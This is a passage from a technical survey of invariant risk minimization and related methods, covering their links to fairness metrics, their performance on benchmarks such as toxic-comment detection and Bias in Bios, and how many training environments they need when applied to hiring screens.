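This fairness criterion is called sufficiency. In hiring, it means that if 60% of women with a certain score do well, so do 60% of men with that score. Zhao and colleagues show that the IRM condition and sufficiency are the same when groups replace environments. Their example of a violation is a widely used healthcare algorithm that gave Black patients the same scores as white patients who were considerably less sick. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients receiving extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

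In the source population, the career-break screen satisfies sufficiency exactly but satisfies neither demographic parity nor equalized odds. Sufficiency holds because, among both men and women, 30% of people with a break and 60% of people without one do well. IRM with sex as the environment would therefore give no reason to remove the break.

When base rates differ, sufficiency is incompatible with equal score distributions, the form of demographic parity that applies to scores. Each group's base rate is an average over its scores:

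P(Y = 1 | A = a) = Σₛ P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) · P(S = s | A = a).

Sufficiency makes the outcome rate at each score equal across groups, and demographic parity makes the distribution of scores equal. If both hold, the base rates must be equal too. When base rates differ, equalized odds conflicts with both sufficiency and predictive parity, except in special cases such as perfect prediction.

Sufficiency is closer to predictive parity, but it applies at each score rather than to everyone above the threshold as a group. If most of the selected women have a score of 0.6 and most of the selected men have a score of 0.8, a larger share of the selected men will do well, even if men and women with the same score are equally likely to do well.

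Invariance between groups also does not protect against a change in population. At the first target, 60% of people with a break do well, again regardless of sex. Comparing men and women with a break would show no difference at either site, and only a comparison between sites would show that the relationship between a break and doing well had changed.

Wald and colleagues connect such comparisons to calibration. A score is calibrated if it matches how often the outcome occurs, so that, for example, 30% of the people who score 0.3 have the outcome. If patients with a score of 0.9 are ill 85% of the time in one hospital and 95% in another, the model may be relying on an unstable relationship. Wald and colleagues prove that a score calibrated in every training environment is invariant across those environments. Conversely, a developer can turn any invariant score into one that is calibrated in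 all of them, without increasing its squared error in any. An employer that wants its scores to mean the same thing for both sexes and at all sites can therefore treat each combination of sex and site as an environment and check calibration in each.

Invariant training methods need records from more than one environment. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) proposes a method for data without environment labels. It first trains an ordinary model, then divides the records into two artificial environments so that the relationship between that model's scores and the actual outcomes differs as much as possible between them. An invariant method then trains a new model on these environments. If the ordinary model relied mainly on career breaks, one environment would contain people for whom a break predicted the outcome well, and the other would contain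 people for whom it was misleading. The approach depends on the first model having learned mostly unstable features. If that model had relied on the work sample instead, the procedure would make the work sample look unstable.

### FAIRM

*FAIRM* (Li and Zhang, 2024) presents a version of IRM with fairness as an explicit aim. Its environments can be groups defined by a protected attribute, and its fairness criterion is multi-calibration, which requires scores to be calibrated in every environment. The developer needs the attribute to define the environments, but the finished model doesn't take it as an input, which is useful where the law restricts use of the attribute.

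FAIRM minimises average squared error under two conditions. For every classifier u that the developer allows, the following quantities must be the same in all training environments:

E[u(Φ(X)) · Y] and E[u(Φ(X))²].

If the classifiers are linear, the best regression weights depend only on quantities of this kind, so when the quantities are equal, the weights are too. Neither condition involves the final classifier, so the software can first discard every representation that fails, then choose the most accurate predictor from the rest. Li and Zhang give an example in which two features both cause the outcome and have the same distribution everywhere. Each feature alone, the pair, and the empty set are all invariant. Some earlier methods keep only the features that appear in every invariant set. Because the empty set is invariant, those methods keep neither feature, while FAIRM keeps both.

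These conditions are stricter than IRM's, which requires only the resulting weights to match. In the linear example, both quantities for the work sample equal s, so they change between the environments with s = 1 and s = 4, and FAIRM rejects the feature that IRM keeps. If sex defines the environments, IRM also accepts the career break, but FAIRM rejects it because 40% of women and 10% of men have one. Giving everyone the same score also fails FAIRM's conditions, since 48% of women and 57% of men do well. Li and Zhang recognise that some condition is needed to guarantee that at least one representation passes, and note that equal average outcomes in all environments would be enough.

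Within a defined class of populations, the ideal version of FAIRM has the smallest possible worst-case error. It is also perfectly calibrated in every environment if its model class can express the true average outcomes. In practice, FAIRM can match this ideal version only if the training environments are diverse enough to expose every unstable representation.

### Does the feature cause the outcome or follow from it?

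An employer with data from a single environment can't use IRM, but it may know something about causes. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, show how this knowledge can determine which fairness constraint to use. They call a predictor f counterfactually invariant to A if

f(X(a)) = f(X(a′)),

where X(a) stands for the features a person would have had if A had been a. If A is sex, each applicant must receive the score that they would have received as the other sex, with whatever résumé they would then have had. This asks for more than ignoring the name on a résumé, because their career might also have been different.

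An auditor can't check counterfactual invariance directly, because nobody can observe both a résumé and its counterfactual version. But Veitch and colleagues prove that a counterfactually invariant score must satisfy a familiar fairness metric, and that the causal structure determines which one.

| How the data arise | What a counterfactually invariant score must satisfy |
|---|---|
| The features follow from the outcome | Equalized odds |
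| The features cause the outcome, and the group and the outcome share a common cause | Demographic parity |
| The features cause the outcome, and selection into the data links the group to the outcome | Equalized odds, if the link is purely spurious |

In each case, the score can use only aspects of the features that the group does not affect. When the features cause the outcome, these aspects have the same distribution in both groups, so the scores do too. A common cause might be a recruitment channel that brings in mostly women and mostly well-trained people. When the outcome causes the features, aspects that the group doesn't affect still reflect the outcome. If more women than men perform well, more women will have high scores. The score distributions must match only among people with the same outcome.

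Selection that depends on the outcome can create a correlation that is absent from the full population. For example, a firm's records may omit people who left before their first appraisal. If poor performers of one sex leave sooner than those of the other, sex and performance will be correlated in the records even if they are unrelated among everyone hired. This correlation is purely spurious if, among people of the same sex, the parts of the input that sex does not affect contain everything useful for predicting performance.

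To train a counterfactually invariant predictor, Veitch and colleagues penalise differences between the groups' score distributions, either overall or separately for each outcome, depending on which metric applies. Choosing the wrong penalty can discard useful information, and in one of their tests on product reviews, the wrong penalty made the model more sensitive to irrelevant changes in wording. Even the right penalty can't guarantee counterfactual invariance, because the model can still treat individuals differently when the distributions are equal.

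In the chest X-ray example, where the outcome causes the features, a predictor that satisfies equalized odds has stable accuracy when the link between sex and pneumonia changes. Makar and D'Amour also prove that the most accurate of all predictors with stable accuracy satisfies equalized odds. Whether equalized odds conflicts with accuracy therefore depends on the populations in which accuracy is measured.

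Their training data also show a practical difficulty. Only 30% of the patients had pneumonia, and only 10% of those were men. A training batch of 64 X-rays would therefore contain about two men with pneumonia, too few for a reliable comparison with the women. Makar and D'Amour instead weight each patient by

P(Y = y) · P(A = a) / P(Y = y, A = a),

which removes the correlation between sex and pneumonia, and then compare the weighted groups as a whole. Each man with pneumonia counts 6.6 times and each woman with pneumonia 0.38 times. This worked better in their experiments, but such large weights can also make training unstable. Makar and D'Amour also point out that a disease doesn't always look the same in both groups. Heart conditions, for example, look very different in children's and adults' electrocardiograms, so the theory would need changes there. In hiring, an interview might likewise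 reveal skill differently in native and non-native speakers.

Veitch and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the best counterfactually invariant predictor at the source is also the best one at the target. The causal relations and the overall share of good outcomes must stay the same, so that only the non-causal link between group and outcome changes. (If the features cause the outcome, the proof needs further assumptions.) Neither career-break target meets these conditions, because the effect of a break on performance changes at the first and the effect of sex on breaks changes at the second. The guarantee therefore covers an employer that starts recruiting through a different channel, but not one where returning from a break is easier.

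Counterfactual invariance can also discard information that is useful everywhere. If sex affects who takes a career break, and a break slows people down at every employer, a counterfactually invariant screen must still ignore the break, whereas IRM with employers as environments would still use it.

### When only downstream proxies are available

The methods described so far work best when some available feature, or combination of features, has a stable relation to the outcome. In *Causal Information Splitting*, Mazaheri, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023) study data that may contain no such feature or combination. The developer cannot observe the outcome's direct causes and effects, such as work ethic, and sees only proxies that these variables influence. A change in conditions may then alter the relation between every proxy and the outcome, in which case searching for a perfectly invariant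 set would leave no features.

Mazaheri and colleagues instead try to minimise what they call context sensitivity, which is how much the environment still reveals about the outcome once the features are known. They classify proxies by the hidden variables they reflect:

- A good proxy reflects a hidden cause of the outcome. Including it usually reduces context sensitivity even if its own relation to the outcome is unstable, because the more a model knows about the cause, the less the environment can add.
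- A bad proxy reflects a hidden effect of the outcome that the environment also influences, and including it makes the model more sensitive.
- An ambiguous proxy reflects both. Previous salary is a possible example, because it depends partly on skill and partly on bonuses that followed good performance and varied with the employer's pay policy.

Developers first use their knowledge of the field to label a few proxies. They then look for other proxies that correlate with these among people with the same outcome, since this suggests a shared source. Before training the final model, they extract the useful part of each ambiguous proxy. For salary, a developer could train one model to predict work-sample results from salary among good performers, and another among poor performers. The final model would use these predictions in place of salary. The split by outcome is essential because, in this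 framework, the good and bad hidden variables are related only through the outcome. Among people with the same outcome, the bad part of salary does not help predict work-sample results, so an ideal model would not use it.

Mazaheri and colleagues tried this on US census data, using models trained on 2019 data to predict who earned over $50,000 in 2021. Education was the good proxy. Commuting time and Medicaid enrolment were ambiguous because the pandemic had changed how much people worked from home and the rules for staying enrolled. Across nine states, average accuracy was 69.8% with the extracted information, 69.2% with education alone and 68.8% with all three original features.

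The theory assumes that each ambiguous proxy can be separated into a good and a bad part. If it can't, some unstable information may remain. The method is also designed only for stable prediction. Work-sample results may differ between men and women, for instance because of unequal access to training. The part of salary that predicts those results would then still carry information about sex.

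## Do invariant methods keep scores fair on new populations?

Invariant training should help most when a shortcut predicts well in the source population but misleads the model in the target population. In *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, Adragna, Creager and colleagues (2020) built such a case from online comments and measured both fairness and accuracy.

### Comments whose topic misleads

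News sites use software to find toxic comments, meaning rude or disrespectful ones likely to drive people out of a discussion. In Civil Comments, a dataset of comments on news articles, human annotators marked about 28% of the comments about Black people as toxic, compared with about 11% of all comments. A model trained on these data can learn to treat the topic as a sign of toxicity and then flag harmless comments about Black people. The protected attribute here is the group a comment is about, which the model has to infer from the words.

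Adragna and colleagues drew three environments of equal size from the dataset. In each one, half the comments were toxic and half were about the chosen group. In the first training environment, 20% of the comments about the group were harmless and 20% of the others were toxic. Both shares were 10% in the second training environment and 90% in the test environment, which reversed the association between group and toxicity. They converted the comments into embeddings and trained two simple classifiers on them, one with ERM and one with IRMv1, the version of IRM with a gradient penalty.

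A rule that flagged every comment about the group and nothing else would be right 85% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the test. To estimate how accurate a model could be if it ignored the group, the researchers trained one on comments that mention no group, and it was right 80.3% of the time.

| Comments about | Accuracy, training environments (ERM / IRM) | Accuracy, reversed environment (ERM / IRM) | Equalized odds gap, reversed (ERM / IRM) | Demographic parity gap, reversed (ERM / IRM) |
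|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 85.3% / 80.6% | 48.2% / 58.1% | 49.6 / 29.8 points | 10.3 / 2.4 points |
| Muslims | 84.7% / 81.1% | 48.6% / 57.0% | 48.8 / 32.5 points | 9.8 / 2.0 points |
| LGBTQ people | 84.4% / 78.7% | 55.7% / 60.5% | 38.2 / 23.6 points | 2.3 / 4.3 points |
| Neurodiversity | 83.0% / 80.3% | 63.0% / 62.5% | 26.9 / 25.0 points | 5.5 / 5.4 points |

(The equalized odds gap is the average of the gaps in false positive and false negative rates.)

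For three of the four groups, IRM was more accurate than ERM and closer to equalized odds on the reversed data. Accuracy and equalized odds improved together because ERM's errors depend on whether a comment mentions the group. For example, ERM flags harmless comments about Black people and misses toxic comments about other things. With IRM, the demographic parity gap shrank for comments about Black people and Muslims but grew for those about LGBTQ people. For neurodiversity, which covers mental illness and learning disabilities, IRM did not improve accuracy and hardly changed the equalized odds gap.

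The improvement for comments about Black people is still less than a third of the distance from 48.2% to the estimated 80%. An equalized odds gap of 30 points is also far from fair.

The smaller parity gaps are weaker evidence than they look. In the reversed environment, 10% of the comments about the group are toxic and 90% of the others are, so a perfect classifier would have an equalized odds gap of zero and a parity gap of 80 points. The limit relating error to differences in base rates implies that a classifier with exact parity could be right at most 60% of the time here, and one that was right 80% of the time would need a parity gap of at least 40 points. IRM's gap of 2.4 points comes with low accuracy, and a more accurate model would have a larger gap.

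Adragna and colleagues checked whether IRM had reduced its use of the group by adding the group to the inputs as a separate feature. On the reversed data, ERM's accuracy fell by an average of 12 points across the four groups, while IRM's fell by about 3. IRM was therefore less sensitive to the group than ERM, but not completely insensitive.

As with previous salary in the linear example, using IRM is worthwhile only if a reversal is likely enough. For comments about Black people, IRM is 4.7 points less accurate if the association stays as it was in training and 9.9 points more accurate if it reverses. If these are the only two possibilities, IRM has the higher expected accuracy when the probability of a reversal exceeds 4.7 / (4.7 + 9.9), or about a third. Someone who cares mainly about equalized odds might choose IRM at a lower probability.

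The researchers also used outcomes from the test environment to choose each method's settings. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method, including the strength of IRM's penalty, discarded those that overfitted, and chose the one with the best accuracy on the training and test environments together. An employer would not have the outcomes needed to do this for a new site before using the screen there.

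### The stable feature was probably length

Adragna and colleagues then asked what IRM was using in place of the group. They represented each comment by the sum of its word embeddings in one version and by their average in another. The sum and the average point in the same direction, so they should carry the same meaning, but the sum is usually larger for longer comments.

With sums, IRM was right 62.3% of the time on the reversed data, averaged over the four groups. With averages, it was right 50% of the time on both the training and the reversed data, no better than guessing. ERM with averages reached 85.1% in training but fell to 12.0% on the reversed data, so it had relied almost entirely on the group. Removing information about length thus left IRM with no stable feature to use. Adragna and colleagues conclude that comment length is the best candidate for the invariant feature, though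 they did not test length on its own.

Length doesn't make a comment toxic, but it happened to have a similar relation to toxicity in all three environments, which came from the same dataset. It might be of little use on a platform that limits the length of posts. Similarly, if longer CVs went with better performance at two employers, IRM could keep CV length as a feature in a hiring screen, which would then fail at a third employer that accepts only one-page CVs.

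### Carefully tuned ordinary training

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ERM with eight specialised methods, including IRM and group DRO, on seven image datasets. Every method had the same networks, the same number of attempts at finding good settings and the same three ways of choosing among them. The study trained 45,900 networks in total. Under all three ways of choosing settings, no method beat ERM's average accuracy by more than one percentage point.

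One of the datasets, Colored MNIST, has the same structure as the comments. The colour of its handwritten digits correlates positively with the label in two environments and negatively in the third. The table gives accuracy on the environment left out of training, averaged over every choice of that environment.

| Data used to choose the settings | Seven datasets (ERM / IRM) | Colored MNIST (ERM / IRM) |
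|---|---|---|
| Held-back records from the training environments | 67.0% / 66.0% | 52.0% / 51.8% |
| Each training environment in turn, left out of training | 63.8% / 62.9% | 34.2% / 36.3% |
| Records from the test environment | 68.9% / 69.2% | 58.5% / 70.2% |

On Colored MNIST, IRM is clearly better only in the last row. This is because colour predicts the label correctly 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, while the digit's shape is right at most 75% of the time because a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong. A developer who chooses settings by accuracy on training data will therefore get a model that uses colour, even if IRM with a stronger penalty would have ignored it. The comments have the same problem because the group alone predicts the label correctly 85% of the time in training, while the estimated maximum accuracy without it is 80%.

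Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete without a way to choose its settings, and they don't consider tuning on the test environment a valid way to compare methods. By that standard, the gains on the comments show what IRM can do with the right penalty, but an employer may be unable to find it.

Their comparison used images and measured only accuracy. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, used data more like a personnel file, with 16 tasks that predict outcomes such as income, unemployment, poverty and hospital readmission from tables of personal information. Each task's data divided naturally into environments, such as regions or groups of people. If causal relations are stable, a model that uses only the causes of the outcome should generalize better to a new environment than one that uses everything.

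The researchers sorted the features with the help of published research and a medical practitioner. They classed a feature as causal if it almost certainly influences the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome influences the feature. A broader "arguably causal" set also included features that plausibly influence the outcome, or where the influence runs both ways. For income, they classed 4 of 23 features as causal and 15, including those 4, as arguably causal.

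On all 16 tasks, models that used all the features had the highest accuracy, within the margin of error, in both familiar and new environments. They also often lost less accuracy than the other models when moved to a new environment. Five tasks included features that are effects of the outcome, and in all five, adding these to the arguably causal features improved accuracy in new environments, although models that used only the effects did extremely badly there in two of the tasks. Eight tasks had enough training environments to run IRM, REx and three related methods, and none of these methods improved on ordinary models with the arguably causal features in any of the eight.

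The causal features predicted little, which partly explains this result. On 7 of the 16 tasks, models that used only those features predicted the more common outcome for essentially everyone. But the broader set didn't beat the full set either. The researchers also sampled 500 random subsets of features for each task, and only a few, all in one educational task, clearly did better.

Nastl and Hardt say their results don't contradict the theory, only the idea that ordinary tabular data meet its assumptions. They also suggest why using every feature might work. If populations differ only in how common each type of person is, the best predictor for one is also the best for the others, and discarding features can only lose information. This is covariate shift in the usual sense, which doesn't include cases where the meaning of a career break changes between employers.

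*When Shift Happens: Confounding Is to Blame* (2025) considers another possible reason, which is that the features in most tables cause the outcome rather than result from it. Its experiments varied the proportion of causes and effects among 50 artificial features, and ordinary methods again performed better. The paper attributes the difficulty to hidden factors that affect both the features and the outcome.

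### Benchmarks rarely reverse a correlation

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied directly to Nastl and Hardt in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*. They looked at income, public health insurance and voting, the three tasks where causal features had done worst by comparison. Many of the non-causal features in these tasks had almost the same relation to the outcome in the old and new environments, so using them improved predictions. The relation changed more for several features that Nastl and Hardt had classed as causal, such as race and place of birth in the income task. Either these features were not causes, or hidden factors affected both them and the outcome.

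Machlanski and colleagues then simulated the missing case. They generated outcomes from

y = ax + s(b · r) + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r stands for the other features, and s sets the strength and direction of their relation to the outcome. With s = 1 in both training and test data, a model with all the features did better than one with x alone. With s = −1 in the test data, the model with x alone did better.

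This result doesn't require a complete reversal. Suppose x and r are independent and average zero, and write V for the variance of b · r. Apart from unavoidable noise, the full model learned at s = 1 has a squared error of (1 − s)²V in the new population, and the model with x alone has an error of s²V. The two are equal at s = ½, so x alone is better once the other features have lost more than half their original effect. But the formula would be the same if r were a cause whose effect changed, so the simulation shows the advantage of a stable feature, whether or not that feature is a cause.

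Other benchmarks have the same limitation as the tabular tasks. *Spawrious* (2023) notes that common image benchmarks either change the scene without reversing a misleading correlation, or contain such a correlation but no new environment to test on. For instance, in a dataset of satellite images, the test images were taken several years after the training images, but the correlations the model had learned did not reverse. Equal performance on such data doesn't show that IRM fails where a proxy reverses.

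IRM may not succeed even there. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports tests on medical data with an artificial correlation that flipped in the test environment. Specialised methods clearly outperformed ERM only when the correlation was so strong that ERM relied on it completely and did worse than chance on the flipped data. Even then, they performed well below a model trained without the artificial correlation. IRM also produced a gain on the comments but remained far below the estimated ceiling.

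The disagreement is therefore mostly about which shifts to expect. On natural shifts like those in these tables, an employer would usually lose accuracy by dropping features. If it has reason to expect a proxy to reverse or lose most of its effect, the tabular results provide little evidence about its case. They also provide little evidence about fairness, because their main comparisons measure accuracy over everyone. A proxy can make a model more accurate overall while causing many wrong decisions about one group, as it did in the original career-break screen on the source population.

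### Faces in photographs and drawings

In *Face4FairShifts*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) report both accuracy and fairness on a benchmark of 100,000 faces with natural differences in style, drawn from photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. At least three people labelled each image. The researchers trained models on three styles and tested them on the fourth, using each style as the test set in turn.

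IRM and ERM were close in accuracy. IRM correctly distinguished elderly people from others 88.4% of the time, and ERM did so 88.0% of the time. For gender, IRM was correct 77.6% of the time and ERM 79.0%. A model can be accurate overall and still miss most of a small group, so the researchers also calculated the F1 score, which is low if a model misses many elderly people or wrongly labels many others as elderly. IRM's F1 score was about 10 points higher than ERM's for age, but slightly lower for gender.

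The fairness results can't show whether invariance helped, because the comparison includes neither ordinary ERM as a baseline nor IRM with the four styles as environments. Lin and colleagues compared six methods designed for fairness or robustness, including the procedure by Creager and colleagues that creates artificial environments and then applies an invariant method. When the task was to predict age, with gender as the protected attribute, this procedure had demographic parity and equalized odds gaps of about 15 points each. The method with the smallest gaps had about 13 points and was also more accurate.

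### Gender as a shortcut to profession

In the most recent tests, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (*Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, 2026) planted shortcuts in book reviews, news articles and film descriptions. In one test, they inserted the word "moon" or "sun" throughout each book review. The word matched the review's label in 70% of cases in one training environment, 90% in the other and none in the test environment. In other tests, a hidden factor influenced both the label and the inserted word, or the researchers selected texts so that a feature such as length correlated with the label. They tested all three kinds of shortcut on each dataset, for a total of nine tests.

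In all nine tests, IRM was more accurate than ERM on the reversed data, by 7 to 58 percentage points. On data like the training data, it was 2 to 12 points less accurate. By the same calculation as for the comments, IRM has the higher expected accuracy if the probability of a reversal is above a threshold that ranges from 4% to 36% across the tests, so the case for IRM can be strong even when a reversal is unlikely.

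These gains are larger than those on the comments, perhaps because an inserted word is much easier to detect than the group a comment is about. Access to the test environment also contributed to the gains, since the researchers chose the usual penalty by its accuracy on reversed data. The results for hidden factors are less certain because, in the experiments for choosing the penalty, ERM was more accurate than IRM in every test with a hidden factor. This contradicts the main results, and the researchers do not explain the difference.

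The test closest to hiring used Bias in Bios, a collection of about 397,000 short biographies. Models had to predict which of two professions a person had, one more common among men and the other among women, such as physician and nurse. Names, pronouns and other wording revealed gender, although it was not a separate input. Grunenwald and colleagues resampled the biographies so that 99% of people in one training environment and 80% in the other had the gender typical of their profession. In the test environment, nobody had the typical gender, so every physician was a woman and every nurse was a man.

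Across ten pairs of professions, average accuracy on the reversed data rose from 43.4% under ERM to 78.8% under IRM. For physicians and nurses, it rose from 35.0% to 83.6%. The benefit was greater for pairs with similar biographies, where the text gives fewer other clues. For attorneys and paralegals, however, accuracy rose from 8.4% to only 47.1%, which is still worse than guessing.

ERM does poorly here partly because the researchers deliberately made 25% of the training labels wrong. They did this because profession is otherwise so easy to identify from the text that gender adds little to a model's predictions. In a single run with six professions, ERM was right 70.6% of the time after the reversal, and only about a quarter of its predictions followed the misleading gender cue. A gender proxy is likely to matter more in hiring, because future performance is much harder to predict from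 a CV than profession is from a biography.

The paper reports no fairness metric for men and women, and an analyst couldn't calculate equalized odds from the reversed data, because they contain no male physicians or female nurses. The higher accuracy means that IRM recognised far more of the female physicians, but it doesn't show whether IRM would treat them like male physicians in a population with both.

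A further experiment shows how an average can hide unequal errors. The researchers inserted one actor's name mainly into positive film reviews and another's mainly into negative ones, then tested the models on reviews with the wrong name. Compared with the same reviews without an inserted name, the wrong name reduced accuracy by 18.6 points under ERM and by only 4.9 points under IRM with a strong penalty. But the 4.9-point loss was the average of a 14.8-point loss on negative reviews and a 5.1-point gain on positive ones. The strong penalty also lowered accuracy over all versions of the reviews from 73.9% to 70.4%. A penalty one-tenth as strong raised that accuracy to 74.5% but left most of the sensitivity to the names.

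None of these studies tests a screen on real hiring outcomes. Bias in Bios records people's professions, not who applied for a job or how well those hired performed, so the large gain on biographies doesn't show that IRM would make a hiring screen fairer at a new employer.

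## How many training environments are needed, and of what kind?

The experiments in which IRM clearly helped used only two training environments, but the researchers had built them so that the misleading feature behaved differently in each. A vendor has to use records from its existing clients, whose applicants, jobs and appraisal systems may be very similar.

### Why pooled records are not enough

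A hypothetical vendor combines equal numbers of records from two employers. In the combined data, a work sample result (pass or fail) matches later performance (good or poor) for 75% of people, and career continuity (unbroken or interrupted) matches it for 85%. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) used these figures for two unnamed features to show that different situations can produce identical data.

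| How often the feature matches performance | Employer 1 | Employer 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: work sample | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Case A: unbroken career | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Case B: work sample | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Case B: unbroken career | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The stable feature is the work sample in case A and the unbroken career in case B. In both cases, the two features are unrelated among people who perform equally well. Every combination of work sample, career and performance is therefore equally common in the pooled records of both cases. For example, both features match performance for 0.75 × 0.85 = 64% of people. No algorithm can distinguish the cases using the pooled records, however many records there are, but a simple comparison can if each record names its employer. Lin and colleagues prove that for any pooled data of this kind, some other process would generate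 the same data but have different stable features.

Naming the employer doesn't help if the unstable feature relates to performance in the same way at both employers. If an unbroken career matched performance for 85% of people at each employer, and the work sample matched it for 75%, both features would look stable, but either could fail at a third employer. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves for a linear model that no amount of data can identify the stable features if the unstable ones relate to the outcome in the same way in every training environment. Even environments that differ may not be enough to identify the stable features. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) includes simulated examples in which two sets of features are both invariant across two environments, and only a third environment rules one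 of them out.

### Five employers and twenty unstable features

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many environments IRM needs. In their model, each person's outcome Y is 1 or −1, and

stable features = Y · μ + noise with variance σ²

unstable features = Y · μₑ + noise with variance σₑ².

The averages μ are the same in every environment, while μₑ and σₑ² depend on the environment e. The developer sees a transformation of all the features and has to learn which parts are stable. The model assumes unlimited data from each environment, so any failure comes from the IRM objective, not small samples.

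If the transformation and the representation are both linear, IRM is certain to discard the unstable features only when there are more environments than unstable features and the environments aren't special combinations of one another. A vendor with 20 unstable features would therefore need at least 21 employers. With five employers, a representation can satisfy the IRM condition exactly and still retain 20 + 1 − 5 = 16 independent combinations of the unstable features.

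With only two training employers, IRM can still rely on two unstable features, such as career continuity and previous salary. Suppose good performers at the first employer average 0.8 points above the midpoint on continuity and 0.2 above it on salary, while poor performers are equally far below. At the second employer, the figures are 0.2 and 0.8. Good performers then average 1.0 above the midpoint on the sum of the two features at both employers. If the noise is also the same, the sum predicts performance in the same way at both, so IRM accepts it. At a third employer, where good performers average 0.5 below the midpoint on each feature, the sum would favour poor performers.

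In general, the vendor's algorithm can look for weights p on the unstable features such that, for some constant c,

p · μₑ = c · σₑ² in every training environment.

Five employers give five equations, which twenty weights can satisfy in many ways. In the proof, the score uses one of the 16 combinations, and the other 15 get no weight because they are not related to performance at any of the five employers. That one combination lowers the training error below what the stable features achieve alone. The unstable solution therefore does better on IRM's own objective, and a vendor that optimised it perfectly would still get the wrong model.

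Rosenfeld and colleagues tested the threshold on artificial data with three stable features and six unstable ones. The stable features alone gave 71.9% accuracy, while the unstable ones could give 99.8% as long as their relation to the label held. When that relation reversed, IRM did about as badly as ERM with fewer than six training environments, occasionally succeeded with exactly six, and came close to the accuracy of the stable features alone with more than six. The researchers had to tune the penalty and learning rate carefully to get these results, because IRM often collapsed to the ERM solution.

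The number 21 refers to independent ways in which features can vary, not to columns in a vendor's database. Zhou and colleagues get the same number in their model, but note that fewer environments can be enough if the unstable relations vary in a simpler pattern. For instance, breaks, salaries and postcodes might all become more or less predictive with the state of the local labour market. Data from a few employers in different labour markets could reveal this shared pattern, but not a later change that affected salaries alone.

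### Neural networks can evade the penalty

With a non-linear model, even many environments may not be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove this by constructing a model that uses only the stable features for people whose unstable features are close to the average of some training environment. For everyone else, it uses all features, as ERM would.

Almost all the training data fall into the region where the model behaves well, so its IRMv1 penalty is tiny. If the noise variance is 1 and there are d unstable features, the share of training data outside that region is at most

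exp(−d · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²) / 8),

where ε, a number above 1, sets the size of the region. With d = 20 and ε = 3, this is 0.7%. In a population far enough from all the training environments, however, the model acts like ERM for nearly everyone, and if the unstable relations reverse strongly enough, almost all its predictions are wrong. A hiring network of this kind would ignore career breaks in applicants who resembled those of the vendor's five clients, and penalise breaks in other applicants. Tests on held-back records from the five clients would be very unlikely to reveal it.

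Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM offers no real improvement over ERM here unless the training environments roughly cover those the model will meet, in which case ERM should do well too. But they prove only that a model with this weakness exists and scores well, not that training will find it. IRM did improve results on the online comments with two environments. Norman and Meir (2025), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning an Invariant Risk Minimization Perspective*, also cite a 2023 proof that the IRM objective leads to robust solutions under suitable assumptions.

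*Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) shows that a network can also avoid the penalty by encoding the environment in its representation. The IRM condition compares people who have the same representation in different environments. If the representation reveals which employer a person applied to, people at different employers never share one, so there is nothing to compare. Revealing the employer also lowers the training error whenever success rates differ between employers. In the paper's dataset of coloured digits, 90% of cases were positive in one training environment and 10% in the other, and colour helped to identify the environment. IRM's accuracy dropped sharply once the misleading signals became stronger than the digit's shape, and balancing the outcomes within each environment did not fix this. Adding a penalty that makes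 the representations of cases with the same outcome overlap across environments significantly improved the results.

In hiring, postcodes could have the same effect. A network could use them to identify which client an applicant had chosen, and they would also carry information about race.

### Different environments or more data?

For a linear model in which environments differ only in how the unstable features follow from the outcome, Zhou and colleagues derive how many records each environment must supply. The critical number is proportional to

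k (d − k) / (E · γ²),

where k of the d features are stable, E is the number of environments, and γ measures how much the unstable features' relation to the outcome varies between them. Doubling the number of environments halves the records needed from each, but doubling the variation cuts them to a quarter. In a simulation with 20 features, four of them stable, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of correctly chosen features from 20%, which is what random choice would achieve, to 100%. Raising the number of records from 200 to 2,000 increased it from 70% to 100%.

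The results on images are harder to interpret. On coloured digits, IRM's accuracy in the worst group rose from 61% to 84% as the environments became more diverse, but ERM's rose almost as much, from 54% to 76%. More varied data may therefore help a vendor whichever method it uses.

The researchers suggest a simple check before using an invariant method, which is to calculate each feature's correlation with the outcome in every environment and see how much it varies. If the correlations generally vary little, they recommend collecting data from more diverse environments rather than from more similar ones. Low variation doesn't show that a feature is stable, though, because the environments may be too alike to reveal its instability.

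Each environment also needs enough records of its own. Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, shows that the number of records needed per environment falls as environments are added, but only down to a fixed minimum, so a vendor can't make up for tiny datasets by having many clients. In the career-break example, 30% of people with a break do well at one site and 60% at the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, an analyst would need about 42 people with a break at each site. If a quarter of staff have had a break, that means about 170 staff per site. The 50 employees that pymetrics requires for a model would include only 12 or 13 people with a break.

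A less ambitious goal may need fewer environments. In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) ask only for a rule whose error is tolerable in nearly all environments of a given family, and assume that some available rule is tolerable in all of them. They show that the number of environments needed depends on how differently the available rules perform across the family, and can be very small if the environments are similar. But their result requires a random sample of environments, and a vendor's clients are not a random sample of employers. Even if chosen at random, five employers would be a small sample. A screen fixed in advance that had unacceptable errors at 45% of employers would still pass at all five about 5% of the time (0.55⁵).

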